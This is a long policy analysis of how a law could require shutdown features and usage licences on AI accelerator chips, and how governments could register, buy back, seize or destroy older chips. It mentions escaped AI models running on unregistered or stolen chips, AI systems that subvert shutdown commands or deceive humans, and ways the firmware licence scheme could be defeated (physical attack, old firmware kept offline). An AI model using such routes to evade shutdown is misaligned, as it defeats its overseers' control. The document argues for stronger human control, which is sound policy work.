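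The EU act requires products to resist unauthorised access and keep their essential functions available after an attack. A mandatory shutdown feature need not break either rule, because a properly signed shutdown order is authorised. But the mandate would conflict with the act if someone found an exploitable flaw in the feature. The act forbids the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, so the manufacturer could be barred from selling the chip with or without the feature. A chip law should suspend sales until the flaw is repaired, and let the regulator approve a temporary setting for chips already in use.

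### The duties of each party

South Australia divided responsibility among manufacturers, installers, agents, owners, the network and several public bodies. SA Power Networks' *CER Compliance Strategy* (2024) reports a 49% gap in August 2021 between the solar systems that should have been online and those that agents could control. It describes the new duties as poorly understood, and lists faulty installation, unreliable internet connections and changed Wi-Fi passwords among the causes of the gap. Contracts for larger generators provided for an audit every three years, but nobody had carried one out.

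A chip law can avoid some of this confusion by giving each task to one party:

| Party | Duty in a chip law | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Keep the feature secure and any servers it needs working until the last chip retires | No rule made solar manufacturers keep their servers reliable |
| Importer | Match each chip to its certificate and report its serial number | The regulator cannot look for chips it has never heard of |
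| Seller | Activate the feature, record the buyer and pass the on-site test | Installers left solar systems wrongly set up |
| Owner | Keep a route open for licences, and report faults and any sale or move | Owners broke the connection without noticing |

The manufacturer's duty has to last longer than an ordinary warranty. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that old chips could keep a weakness in their security mechanism long after manufacturers have fixed it in newer ones. Manufacturers also go bankrupt, so the law should require them to deposit the design files and update keys with an independent body that can take over.

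### Disabling the feature and exemptions

California lets owners turn off the lock, but a chip law cannot allow this. It should forbid anyone to disable the shutdown feature, to knowingly use a chip on which it has been disabled, or to sell tools or services for disabling it. South Australia closes a related gap by applying its new rule to an old solar system when certain parts are replaced. A chip law's repair clause should likewise prevent owners from fitting a replacement board that lacks the feature.

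The ban on breaking the shutdown feature needs an exception for security researchers. If attacking the Clipper chip had been a crime, the AT&T researcher who found its flaw might have kept quiet, and the flaw would have been just as useful to criminals. Researchers should be free to break the feature on a limited number of machines they have registered, as long as they give the results to the maker and the regulator first.

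Other exemptions should protect functions rather than types of owners. California applied the lock to doctors' phones too, but made sure any locked phone could still call for help. A chip law can likewise cover hospitals but require them to have a backup.

California also exempted phone models introduced before 2015 that companies could not reasonably redesign. The exemption did little harm because people replace phones often and new models come out every year. A similar exemption in a chip law would be a serious mistake, because almost no current accelerator could gain the feature without a redesign, and a manufacturer could keep an old model in production for years. Any exemption should end on a fixed date, even if the manufacturer is still selling the model. Chips that customers already own need separate rules.

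### Start date

California gave phone companies about ten months between the governor's signature and the first compliant phones. That was practical because Apple's phones already had a lock. Chipmakers have nothing comparable yet and would need two to three years to redesign their chips.

Even simpler schemes can be delayed. The Australian state of New South Wales has postponed its emergency solar shutoff scheme until late 2026 and will not cover the whole state until early 2027, according to *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism CER Installer Portal Project Update 2* (2026). The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) advises governments to allow three to five years for learning by doing.

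For chips, the duty could begin 30 months after an independent laboratory confirms that one design meets the standard. Manufacturers might try to delay the law by not submitting a workable design, so the government should pay for at least one prototype. Until then, the law could require a simpler licence check in firmware, which is easier to defeat but would give the authoriser practice with real customers.

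This timetable would leave the most important period uncovered, and people who expect dangerous AI within a few years will find it far too slow. But an earlier date would effectively ban new accelerators, and a legislature that wants to do that should pass an explicit ban.

### Penalties

In California, someone who knowingly sells an unlawful phone at retail faces a fine of $500 to $2,500 per phone. Only the attorney general, a district attorney or a city attorney can sue to collect it. When hackers defeat the lock, the seller is liable only if the company behind the lock had already warned that nobody could repair the weakness.

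A fine of $2,500 per device is a serious threat to a shop that sells phones, but it would add only 8% to the price of an H100, which cost around $31,000 in 2025 on Scher and colleagues' figures. A buyer who wanted 10,000 chips that nobody could turn off would pay $25 million on top of about $310 million, and might think that worth paying. The maximum fine should be several times the value of the chip. Makers and importers should be liable even if they did not know about the defect, because they are the ones who can test for it, but a shop that relied on a genuine certificate should not be.

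The threat of losing permission to trade can motivate a company more than a fine. Vorrath (2023) reports in *Three strikes and out* that SA Power Networks began checking installers automatically in May 2023. An installer whose compliance rate stays below 90% for 21 days after a first warning faces limits on applying to connect new systems. A chip regulator could similarly refuse a company's new models, or hold its shipments at the border, until the company repairs the chips it has already sold. The regulator should not impose these restrictions for faults that the company reported itself, or companies will stop looking for faults.

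### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states are moving in the opposite direction. Montana's governor signed the first right-to-compute law on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines computing resources to include hardware.

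An earlier version of the Montana bill would have required operators to be able to disable an AI system controlling critical infrastructure. Lawmakers replaced this shutdown requirement with a duty to write a risk management policy.

A state law on shutdown features would have trouble passing Montana's test. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, but under the act a court would also consider whether less restrictive means could achieve it. Opponents would cite monitoring large data centres or cutting their power as alternatives, and would argue that nobody can demonstrate the need for a feature that no laboratory has shown to work. A law confined to powerful accelerators would have a better chance than one that covered every laptop. The duty on makers might also survive more easily than the expiring licence, which directly limits what owners can do with their property.

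Montana's act binds only state and local bodies and leaves federal law untouched, so it does not limit Congress. A later state legislature can normally override an ordinary statute, but according to its text, the act expresses rights already in the state constitution, and a court might agree.

Right-to-compute laws have spread more slowly than their supporters hoped. New Hampshire's bill did not become law in 2026 and went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). State Policy Network's *Right to compute explained*, which promotes such laws, lists bills introduced in Ohio and South Carolina. The industry group NetChoice supported the New Hampshire bill, arguing that compliance costs can turn regulation into a de facto ban. A chip law with too early a start date would act as such a ban.

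### Signs of a badly drafted duty

The easiest failure to miss is certification based on paperwork alone. A regulator may report that every model on the market has a certificate even though nobody has tried to stop a chip taken from a shop or a working data centre. If the regulator publishes the number of certificates but not how many chips halted in the last drill, it is probably not measuring whether the shutdown feature works.

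If features arrive switched off, the authoriser's count of chips requesting licences can be compared with the number that importers report bringing into the country. Some of the difference will be spare chips in boxes, but a gap close to South Australia's 49% would mean that sellers are not activating the feature or that owners have found a way around it.

Grey imports are genuine products that dealers bring in without the maker's permission, often from a country with different rules. California's law would miss many of them, because it exempts second-hand phones and covers only phones sold in the state or shipped to a consumer there. If an accelerator law had the same exemption for used devices, a dealer could run new accelerators abroad for a day and import them as used. The ban should therefore apply to every import, new or used. A sudden rise in imports of "used" servers containing the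 latest chips would suggest that dealers have found a gap in the clause.

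## Dealing with devices already in use

A ban on new chips without a shutdown feature does nothing about the chips people already own. Even for new chips, it would take years to have much effect. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne and colleagues, Center for a New American Security, 2024) estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years of work to make built-in controls secure enough. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Aarne and colleagues expect another four years to pass before enough chips have the controls, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Most of that time probably still lies ahead, because Ansari found no working prototype in April 2026.

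### An invented country with 200,000 old chips

Suppose that a country has 200,000 accelerators on the day the requirement takes effect, that its stock doubles every year, and that every new chip complies. If no old chips break or leave the country, the numbers are:

| Years after the start | All chips | Old chips | Old share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 50% |
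| 2 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 3,200,000 | 200,000 | 6% |

Annual doubling is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. The number of chips grows more slowly than capacity because each generation is more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google rose by about 65% but their total computing capacity doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

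As old chips become a smaller share of the total, they matter less for training, but no less for running an escaped model. A copy of a terabyte-sized model runs on 16 H100s, so 200,000 H100s could run 12,500 copies, however many compliant chips the country has bought since.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that delay makes the problem bigger, because manufacturers keep selling chips without the feature in growing numbers. If the same country had 200,000 chips when it passed the law but the requirement began 30 months later, it would then have about 1.1 million chips without the feature. A legislature that has to wait for a workable design should therefore start dealing with existing chips before the requirement for new ones takes effect.

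### How long accelerators stay in use

Old chips would be a minor problem if they wore out quickly. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their GPUs over five or six years in their accounts, according to Fortune (2026), but an analyst quoted there thinks the chips lose their economic value in about three. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports estimates of two or three years and cites a Meta study that found a 9% annual failure rate. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains how a working chip can become worthless. A data centre with limited power earns more from a newer chip that does several times as much work per watt. Eventually the old chip earns less than its electricity and cooling cost.

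But so far, companies have kept old chips for longer than these estimates suggest. The blogger Goedecke cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with Nvidia A100s, which date from 2020. The cloud company CoreWeave reportedly plans to rent out A100s through 2029 (Digital Citizen, *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029*). These companies look more profitable if their chips last longer, so their claims deserve some caution. But chip rents have also risen. Duprey (2026), in *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*, cites Nvidia's finance chief for increases in 2026 of 20% for the H100 and 15% for the A100.

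At Meta's failure rate, about 125,000 of the hypothetical country's 200,000 old chips would still work after five years, and 86,000 after nine. Many would have left the large data centres by then, because a company that replaces its chips can sell the old ones, and the buyers may be harder to trace. The old chips' inefficiency would not deter a thief, or an AI system running on stolen machines, since someone else pays for the electricity. The law therefore has to control what owners do with chips they no longer want.

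### Exemption with registration

The mildest option is to let owners keep their old chips if they register them. Owners would report each chip's serial number and location, and later any sale, move or permanent failure. They could sell only to other registered owners and would have to send failed chips to an approved recycler.

Registration should work well for large companies, because the regulator could compare their returns with the manufacturers' sales records. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the computing capacity it tracked at the end of 2025. If five companies own the same share of chips in the invented country, they have 142,000, and everyone else has 58,000. If the five register all of theirs but one in ten of the other chips stays hidden, the register would be 97% complete, but the missing 5,800 chips could still run 362 copies of a terabyte-sized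 model.

Some people will own smuggled chips, or chips from a dealer who did not ask where they came from. They will not register if doing so could get them prosecuted. A six-month amnesty would help if the law stops prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of how the owner got the chip. It should cover only chips already in the country when the government announces it, or smugglers could bring in more before the deadline. After the amnesty, owning an unregistered chip would become an offence.

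Honest owners may also avoid registering if they suspect that the register will be used to confiscate their chips later. The statute should therefore specify from the start whether owners will eventually have to give up their chips, and how much they would be paid. Promising payment only for registered chips would give owners a reason to register.

A register cannot stop a chip, but officials can use it to find out whom to call and which building's power to cut. If the owner cooperates, that is much of what they would need in an emergency. The register also has to come before any of the stricter options, because the government cannot update, move or buy chips it does not know about.

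### Adding usage licences through firmware

New firmware could add a usage licence system to some old chips. Aarne et al. and Kulp et al. proposed the general idea, and Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version for chips already sold. He later set this design aside in favour of licence checks in the circuits. He estimates that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version would take six months, and deployment would take perhaps a year.

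Here the firmware does the checking and counting that the circuits do in the later design. Each licence allows one chip a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eight days on an A100 running at 1,410 million cycles a second.

The chip needs three security features for this to work:

- **Firmware verification.** The chip starts only with firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so an owner cannot write a version without the licence check.
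- **Rollback protection.** A counter that can only go up records the oldest firmware version the chip may use. Without it, an owner could reinstall the signed version from before the update.
- **Secure permanent memory.** The chip keeps its identity and a record of used licences where the owner cannot change them. Otherwise, the owner could use one licence again and again, or share it among thousands of chips.

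Petrie reads Nvidia's documentation as suggesting that the H100 has all three, but he could not tell how much of its secure memory is free. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence permanently used up one bit, a chip with 100 unused bits and five years of life left would need licences that lasted at least 18 days on average. Three-day licences would need about 600 bits. Alternatively, Petrie suggests, the chip could generate a fresh request each time it starts, as in his later design. It would then not need to keep this record, but the system would be more complicated.

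The system is vulnerable to physical attack. Someone with the right equipment might interfere with the circuit that counts cycles or the one that halts the chip. Petrie thinks such attacks could be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, which is some protection against an illegal training run but little against someone who needs only 16. A software flaw could also last for years, because if the manufacturer signs a flawed version, anyone whose chip has not moved past that version can keep exploiting it.

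Getting owners to install the update may be harder than writing it. Petrie suggests requiring installation by law or, failing that, making it a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. Updated chips could prove their status by signing a report with a secret key stored inside them. These measures should persuade a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but they will not persuade a smuggler, who can keep chips offline with the old firmware indefinitely.

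The plan also depends on the manufacturer, because nobody else can sign firmware that the chip will accept. The United States could order Nvidia to sign the firmware. A country that imports all its chips would have to persuade Nvidia, and perhaps the US government, to provide firmware controlled by that country's own authoriser.

Old machines can also be upgraded by adding hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server, or replacing an existing part, such as the network controller, with one that also supervises the accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years. An added part is easier to separate from the accelerator than a built-in one, so it would be most useful where inspectors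 can check that it is still there. Technicians would also have to visit every server to install it.

### Moving chips to supervised sites

Chips that cannot take an update could keep running in buildings where someone else can shut them down. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and make sure nobody removed any. *Mechanisms to Verify* says that such physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access, whereas most technical checks still need years of research. A treaty could use similar sites to reassure other countries.

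Most chips would not have to move. In the invented country, the 142,000 chips owned by large companies are probably already in big data centres, and supervising them would mean sending inspectors there. The other 58,000 would need space and electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed for the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 58,000 chips would need about 40 megawatts, which is small for a modern AI data centre.

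Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them over the internet. This would suit a software company better than a military laboratory or a hospital that cannot send patient data elsewhere. Supervised sites could also restrict what the chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another but an outside connection only fast enough for text. Such groups could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join others in a large training run. A dangerous model could still run inside one group, so the site would need a way to cut the power.

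### Buying the chips back

A buyback removes the chips permanently. If Anyone Builds It's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* puts the cost of nine H100s at $270,000 or more, which is at least $30,000 each. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still describes AI chips as costing tens of thousands of dollars each. At $30,000 each, replacing all 200,000 chips in the invented country would cost $6 billion.

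Used chips should cost less. The stock has been doubling annually, so half the chips would be less than a year old and the average age would be about 1.4 years. If a chip loses value evenly over five years, the whole stock would then cost $4.3 billion. An average age of two years, which is too high for a stock growing this fast, would mean the average chip had lost two-fifths of its value and was worth $18,000, bringing the total to $3.6 billion.

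Chips may also lose value faster at first. The National Law Review cites reports that H100 systems sell for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. In Gulf News, the financial analyst Gil Luria estimates that chips lose 85–90% of their value within three to four years. If they lose 85% in three years at a constant yearly rate, a two-year-old chip is worth about $8,500.

| Assumption | Price per chip | Cost of 200,000 chips |
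|---|---|---|
| Replacement with new chips | $30,000 | $6.0 billion |
| Even loss over five years, stock doubling yearly | $21,600 | $4.3 billion |
| Even loss over five years, average age two | $18,000 | $3.6 billion |
| 85% loss in three years, all chips aged two | $8,500 | $1.7 billion |

Even the highest figure could be too low to persuade owners to sell voluntarily. Fortune's analyst calculates that an H100 earned $36,000 in profit in its second year. An owner who expected to earn that much again would lose out by accepting $18,000, and might refuse $30,000 if replacements were hard to get. Epoch AI also notes that chip prices exclude the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings. An owner who can't reuse the old server with a compliant chip will want payment for the server too.

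The government could save money by waiting two more years, but the chips would remain outside the shutdown system in the meantime. After those two years, the chips would be four years old on average and worth about $6,000 each if they lose value at a steady rate, so the bill would fall from $3.6 billion to $1.2 billion. For people who expect dangerous AI soon, the extra $2.4 billion spent by acting now would buy two years of protection.

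Paying too much would encourage imports. If the government paid $30,000 for a chip that sells for $8,500 abroad, dealers would import old chips to sell to it. David Krueger's plan to eliminate AI chips would perhaps offer much more than unaccounted-for chips are worth, which might bring hidden ones into the open. Limiting payment to chips registered by an earlier date would prevent the imports but exclude the owners Krueger wants to reach. A short paid amnesty, announced only once and without warning, would be a reasonable compromise.

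Some owners need replacements more than money, so a university or hospital could exchange its old chips for compliant ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that development banks and other funds subsidise the first chips with built-in controls in public services such as health and education. The funders could also require recipients to hand in their old machines.

### Compulsory surrender

The strictest option sets a date after which nobody may own an old chip without the feature, even a registered one. Owners would have to deliver their chips to an approved site, where an independent witness would match the serial numbers to the register and watch the chips being crushed. Whether the state must compensate owners depends on its constitution. A ban covers owners who refuse to sell because their chips are profitable, but it gives dishonest owners a stronger reason to hide chips.

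In a similar programme, the United States ordered smaller telephone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which it considered a security risk, and offered to reimburse them. Congress's first appropriation did not cover the approved costs, and many companies could not finish until it provided more. Their networks had to keep working, so the programme had to pay for new equipment and labour as well as disposal. A chip programme would face the same costs wherever a hospital or bank depended on the old machines. A budget based on the resale value of used chips would therefore probably be too small.

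Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns after a mass shooting in 1996, and paid owners to surrender them. Owners handed in hundreds of thousands of guns. But some states had not required people to register rifles and shotguns before the ban, so nobody knew exactly how many of the banned guns existed, and estimates of the share surrendered vary. Without a register of chips, a government could likewise report destroying a large number without knowing how many were still hidden. Chips are easier to count than guns were, because a few companies make them and most are in large data centres.

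### Combining the options

A country can use different options for different chips. Suppose the invented country registers 194,200 of its 200,000 chips, and nine in ten of these can take the new firmware. About 175,000 chips would then have a usage licence within perhaps a year. The government could buy the other 19,000 or so registered chips at $18,000 each for about $350 million, a tenth of the price of buying every chip. Owners who refused to sell could move their chips to a supervised site.

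If the firmware works, this is much better value than a general buyback. If someone finds a cheap way to defeat it, the country will have 175,000 chips that it can shut down only by reaching their owners. The largest data centres should therefore have inspectors even after the update, and the government should keep the power to require owners to surrender their chips later.

The 5,800 hidden chips would remain under either plan. A general buyback would cost about $3.1 billion more than the combined plan but would recover none of them unless their owners chose to sell. Some of that money would be better spent on inspectors, rewards for people who report hidden chips, and checks on the second-hand market.

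## Authorising seizure and destruction

An inspector who finds one of these hidden chips needs legal authority to seize it and further authority to destroy it. Most legal systems already give officials such powers over unsafe or unlawful goods. Treating owners fairly is harder with accelerators than with counterfeit handbags, because an accelerator can cost $30,000, can serve as security for a loan, and may have been bought lawfully.

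### When destruction adds something

An unplugged chip cannot run anything, so the state has several ways to make it harmless without destroying it:

| Measure | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling | New firmware refuses to start the chip | Someone finds a way to restore the old firmware |
| Sealing | Inspectors seal the machine where it stands | The owner breaks the seal between inspections |
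| Storage | Officials keep the chip in a warehouse | Thieves take it, or a later government uses it |
| Destruction | Officials crush or shred the chip | Nobody can undo a mistake |

Blowing a chip's internal fuses belongs in the last row, because it leaves the owner with scrap.

Seized chips lose value in storage. If a $30,000 chip loses its value evenly over five years, each day in a warehouse costs its owner about $16, and a seizure of 10,000 chips costs about $164,000 a day. After five years, the owner has lost as much as if officials had crushed the chips on the first day. A law that allows indefinite storage therefore lets officials impose the same loss as destruction without the safeguards that apply to destruction.

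Destruction is most useful when nobody can make the chip compliant and the owner will not keep it at a supervised site. It adds little if new firmware can make the chip compliant. Destruction also protects the public from the state, since a government that wanted a secret data centre might be tempted to use a warehouse of 10,000 accelerators. Foreign governments may also want proof that the chips are gone.

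### Powers that governments already have

Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020, the European Union's general law on checking products, applies when a product may endanger its users or does not conform to EU product rules. The authority must then require the responsible business to take proportionate corrective action by a deadline. The listed actions range from fixing the fault to "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". Article 18 normally gives the business at least 10 working days to respond before the authority acts, but in an urgent case the authority can act first and hear the business afterwards.

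The regulation already covers products under the Cyber Resilience Act, so authorities could use these powers to enforce a shutdown requirement added to that act. However, the regulation is aimed at manufacturers, importers, distributors and other businesses with duties under product law. A data centre that bought chips for its own use might not be covered unless the chip law also gave it duties.

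British law gives courts a larger role. Under the UK's product security act of 2022, the enforcement authority can ask a court to order the forfeiture of stock that breaks the security rules, which means the owner loses it to the state. Section 16 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 sets out a fuller procedure. A magistrates' court must be satisfied that the goods breach a safety rule, but it can infer this about a whole consignment from representative items. The court then has the goods destroyed unless it releases them for repair or scrap.

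Customs officers have the most routine powers to seize and destroy goods. Section 1526(e) of title 19 of the US Code requires US officers to seize imports bearing a counterfeit trademark and, after forfeiture, to destroy them unless the trademark's owner agrees to another use. Under the EU's Regulation 608/2013, officers can destroy suspected counterfeits without a court ruling if the trademark's owner confirms the infringement and agrees to the destruction, and the importer does not object within 10 working days. Under a similar rule for chips, courts would not need to hold hearings about shipments that smugglers have abandoned.

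The US National Firearms Act covers machine guns, short-barrelled shotguns and certain other weapons, but not ordinary pistols. Possessing a covered weapon that is not registered to the possessor is a crime, and any covered weapon involved in a violation is subject to seizure and forfeiture. The government may destroy a forfeited weapon, keep it for official use or sell it to a state, but may not sell it to the public.

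India already has a rule for electronics similar to what a chip law would need. A 2019 notification from its Directorate General of Foreign Trade bans imports of listed electronic goods that aren't registered with the Bureau of Indian Standards. Importers must re-export such goods. If they don't, customs officers damage the goods beyond use and dispose of them as scrap.

Under all of these laws, breaking the rule is enough, without proof that a particular item was about to hurt someone. A chip law could use the same threshold. But it should not copy India's preference for re-export, because an accelerator without a shutdown feature can run an escaped model in any country. World trade rules already bar customs authorities from sending counterfeit goods abroad unaltered, other than in exceptional cases. A chip law could allow export only to the manufacturer for repair, or to a country that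 would keep the chip under supervision.

### The bill to destroy superintelligence

A bill in Congress also orders destruction, but of AI systems. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee. According to Sanders's summary, a new federal department would supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, explains that the department could also order companies to disconnect dangerous AI systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative.

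The summary defines superintelligence as a kind of AI system and does not mention chips. The bill seems to affect hardware only through its penalties. Tom's Guide reports that assets associated with violations could be forfeited, and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds that the government could dissolve a company and confiscate its assets. Those assets might well include accelerators, but the company would lose them as punishment for building or running a forbidden system. Merely owning chips without a shutdown feature would apparently break no rule in the bill, and neither article describes a duty to destroy confiscated chips.

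The bill would ban both superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban might cover systems that companies already sell if it is read broadly. In their summary, the sponsors describe removing dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, but destroying only superintelligence itself.

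Destroying an AI system means deleting its weights. An accelerator's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the lasting copies of the weights are on storage drives, possibly in many buildings. Crushing the accelerators would therefore not delete the model. Any accelerators left intact could run another model after this one was deleted.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. HK01 reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the new Democratic majority to make a pause on advanced AI its first priority, but the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January.

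### The steps a statute needs

The time limits in this table are examples.

| Step | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Finding | A laboratory isolates the chip and confirms that it still runs after any valid licence would have expired |
| Notice | The regulator sends the evidence to the owner, the user and any registered lender, and nobody may move the chip |
| Repair or export | The owner has 30 days to make the chip compliant or send it to an approved destination |
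| Seizure | Officials take the chip under a judge's warrant if the owner does neither |
| Hearing | An independent tribunal hears the case within 30 days of the seizure, and the regulator has to prove its finding |
| Destruction order | The tribunal lists each serial number and explains why a milder measure would fail |
| Record and proof | Two outside witnesses check the chips and watch the destruction, and the regulator publishes the number destroyed |

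The finding has to rest on a test of the chip itself. A chip that never requests a licence may be an unused spare, and one that has stopped working may have a bad connection. Neither explanation applies to a chip that keeps running without a licence.

Giving notice before seizure works for a cloud company with a fixed address, but a smuggler would use the 30 days to move the chips. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the US Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without a prior hearing, partly because the owner could have moved or hidden it. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Court normally required notice and a hearing before the seizure of a house, which can't be hidden. Accelerators are much more like the yacht, so a judge should be able to authorise immediate seizure where the owner is likely to hide the chips, with notice straight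 afterwards.

The Constitution sets a low minimum for the later hearing. *Culley v. Marshall* (2024) held that owners of seized cars were entitled to a timely forfeiture hearing, but not to an earlier hearing on whether the police could keep the cars in the meantime. A chip law should require a faster hearing than the Constitution does, because chips can lose much of their value during a delay.

Proof of destruction has to guard against dishonest officials as well as dishonest owners. Someone could report crushing 500 chips but sell 50 of them. Witnesses should read each chip's built-in identity electronically just before destruction, because anyone can swap a printed label. The chip itself should be destroyed, not just the circuit board, because a skilled workshop can move an intact chip to a new board. The owner should get back the rest of the server and the scrap.

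### Data, lenders and evidence

Customers' files are usually on a server's storage drives, not its accelerators, so officials rarely need to take the drives when they seize an unlawful accelerator. The statute should limit the seizure to the accelerator and require a separate warrant for data. It should also give customers time to copy their work, except for any model that officials suspect is dangerous.

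Without such a rule, customers of the file-hosting service Megaupload lost access to files on more than a thousand rented servers when US prosecutors shut the service down in 2012. One customer, the videographer Kyle Goodwin, was still asking a court for his footage years later, although nobody had accused him of a crime.

Lenders also have a lot to lose. In 2023, the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. American courts have given little protection to lenders and other innocent parties. In *Calero-Toledo*, a leasing company lost its yacht even though it knew nothing about the marijuana on board. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), a woman lost her share of the family car because her husband had used it for sex with a prostitute.

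Congress has since given innocent owners a defence in most federal civil forfeiture cases. But the defence does not cover property that is illegal to possess, as a chip without a shutdown feature would be. It also does not apply to forfeitures under customs or firearms law. A chip law should specify which procedure it uses and include its own protection for lenders and leasing companies. The law could let them take over the chip if they made it compliant, or give them a share of any fine on the person responsible. A lease should end when the state destroys the chip, so that the lessee does not go on paying for it.

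If prosecutors charge the owner, the chips are also evidence. *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) held that failing to preserve potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's right to due process only if the police acted in bad faith. That is a weak rule to rely on when officials deliberately crush the chips, so the statute should require them to keep some until the trial and any appeal are over.

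Suppose officials seize 5,000 chips of one model and keep a random sample of 50. If a tenth of the shipment were compliant, the chance of finding no compliant chip in the sample would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A sample with no compliant chips is therefore good evidence that the whole model lacks the feature. It is much weaker evidence that every chip has been tampered with, because people tamper with chips individually. If 2% of the chips were still intact, the sample would miss all of them 36% of the time, and the state might destroy 100 lawful chips worth $3 million. In tampering cases, the laboratory should therefore test every chip.

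### Destruction before a hearing

Chicago once let its health officers destroy rotten food without a hearing. A cold-storage company objected in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), a case about 47 barrels of poultry. It argued there was no emergency, because the poultry would stay in the same condition for three months, leaving officials plenty of time for a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled for the city. It held that the legislature could decide whether to require a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards and the officers would then have to prove the food was unfit.

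In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let a city destroy spoiled poultry without a hearing first, even though it posed no immediate danger in cold storage. An unplugged chip is similar, so the case seems to support immediate destruction. But the Court has since become more demanding. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest in acting without them. An accelerator is valuable, checking whether it lacks the shutdown feature is technical, and taking it away usually ends the danger. The government could therefore easily justify seizing a chip immediately, but usually not destroying it immediately.

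The exception is a chip that officials can reach but cannot safely remove or keep. They might control a building for only an hour before an armed group returns. A statute could allow destruction if a senior official records the reason and a judge, when one can be reached, approves it by telephone. A hearing should follow within days, with the burden of proof on the state. If the state was wrong, it should pay the price of a new chip rather than the lower price of a used one.

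### When the United States has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, which courts call a "taking". But governments also have the "police power" to restrict or even destroy property to prevent harm, often without paying.

The strongest precedent for destroying property without paying the owner for its value is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered red cedars near apple orchards cut down because the cedars carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined apples. The owners had done nothing unlawful. They could keep the wood, and a court allowed them $100 for the cost of removal, but nothing for the lost value of the trees. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, holding that a state may destroy one kind of property to save another that the legislature considers more valuable to the public.

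The human lives at stake in a chip law matter more than the apples Virginia protected by destroying cedars, but the evidence is weaker. Virginia could show that the fungus spread from cedars to nearby orchards, whereas a legislature would be destroying most chips because of what someone might run on them.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), however, the Court found a taking. A federal programme to support raisin prices required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one season. The Court held that personal property has the same protection as land when the government physically appropriates it. If a government moved confiscated chips into its own data centre, the facts would be very close to those of *Horne*. The statute should therefore bar the state from using or selling confiscated chips.

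Courts have not settled how broadly *Horne* applies. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a state ban on devices that make rifles fire faster, including those people already owned. Two of the three judges held that Maryland owed no payment because it had banned the devices without appropriating them. Opponents of a chip law would answer with *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Supreme Court warned that new rules might make personal property worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. They could argue that this warning does not cover accelerators, which earn money by running.

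### The bump-stock rule

The federal government required owners of bump stocks, devices that use a rifle's recoil to make it fire rapidly, to destroy them or hand them in by March 26, 2019, without compensation. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had told manufacturers for years that many bump stocks were lawful. It reversed itself in December 2018 and classed them as machine guns, after a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in October 2017.

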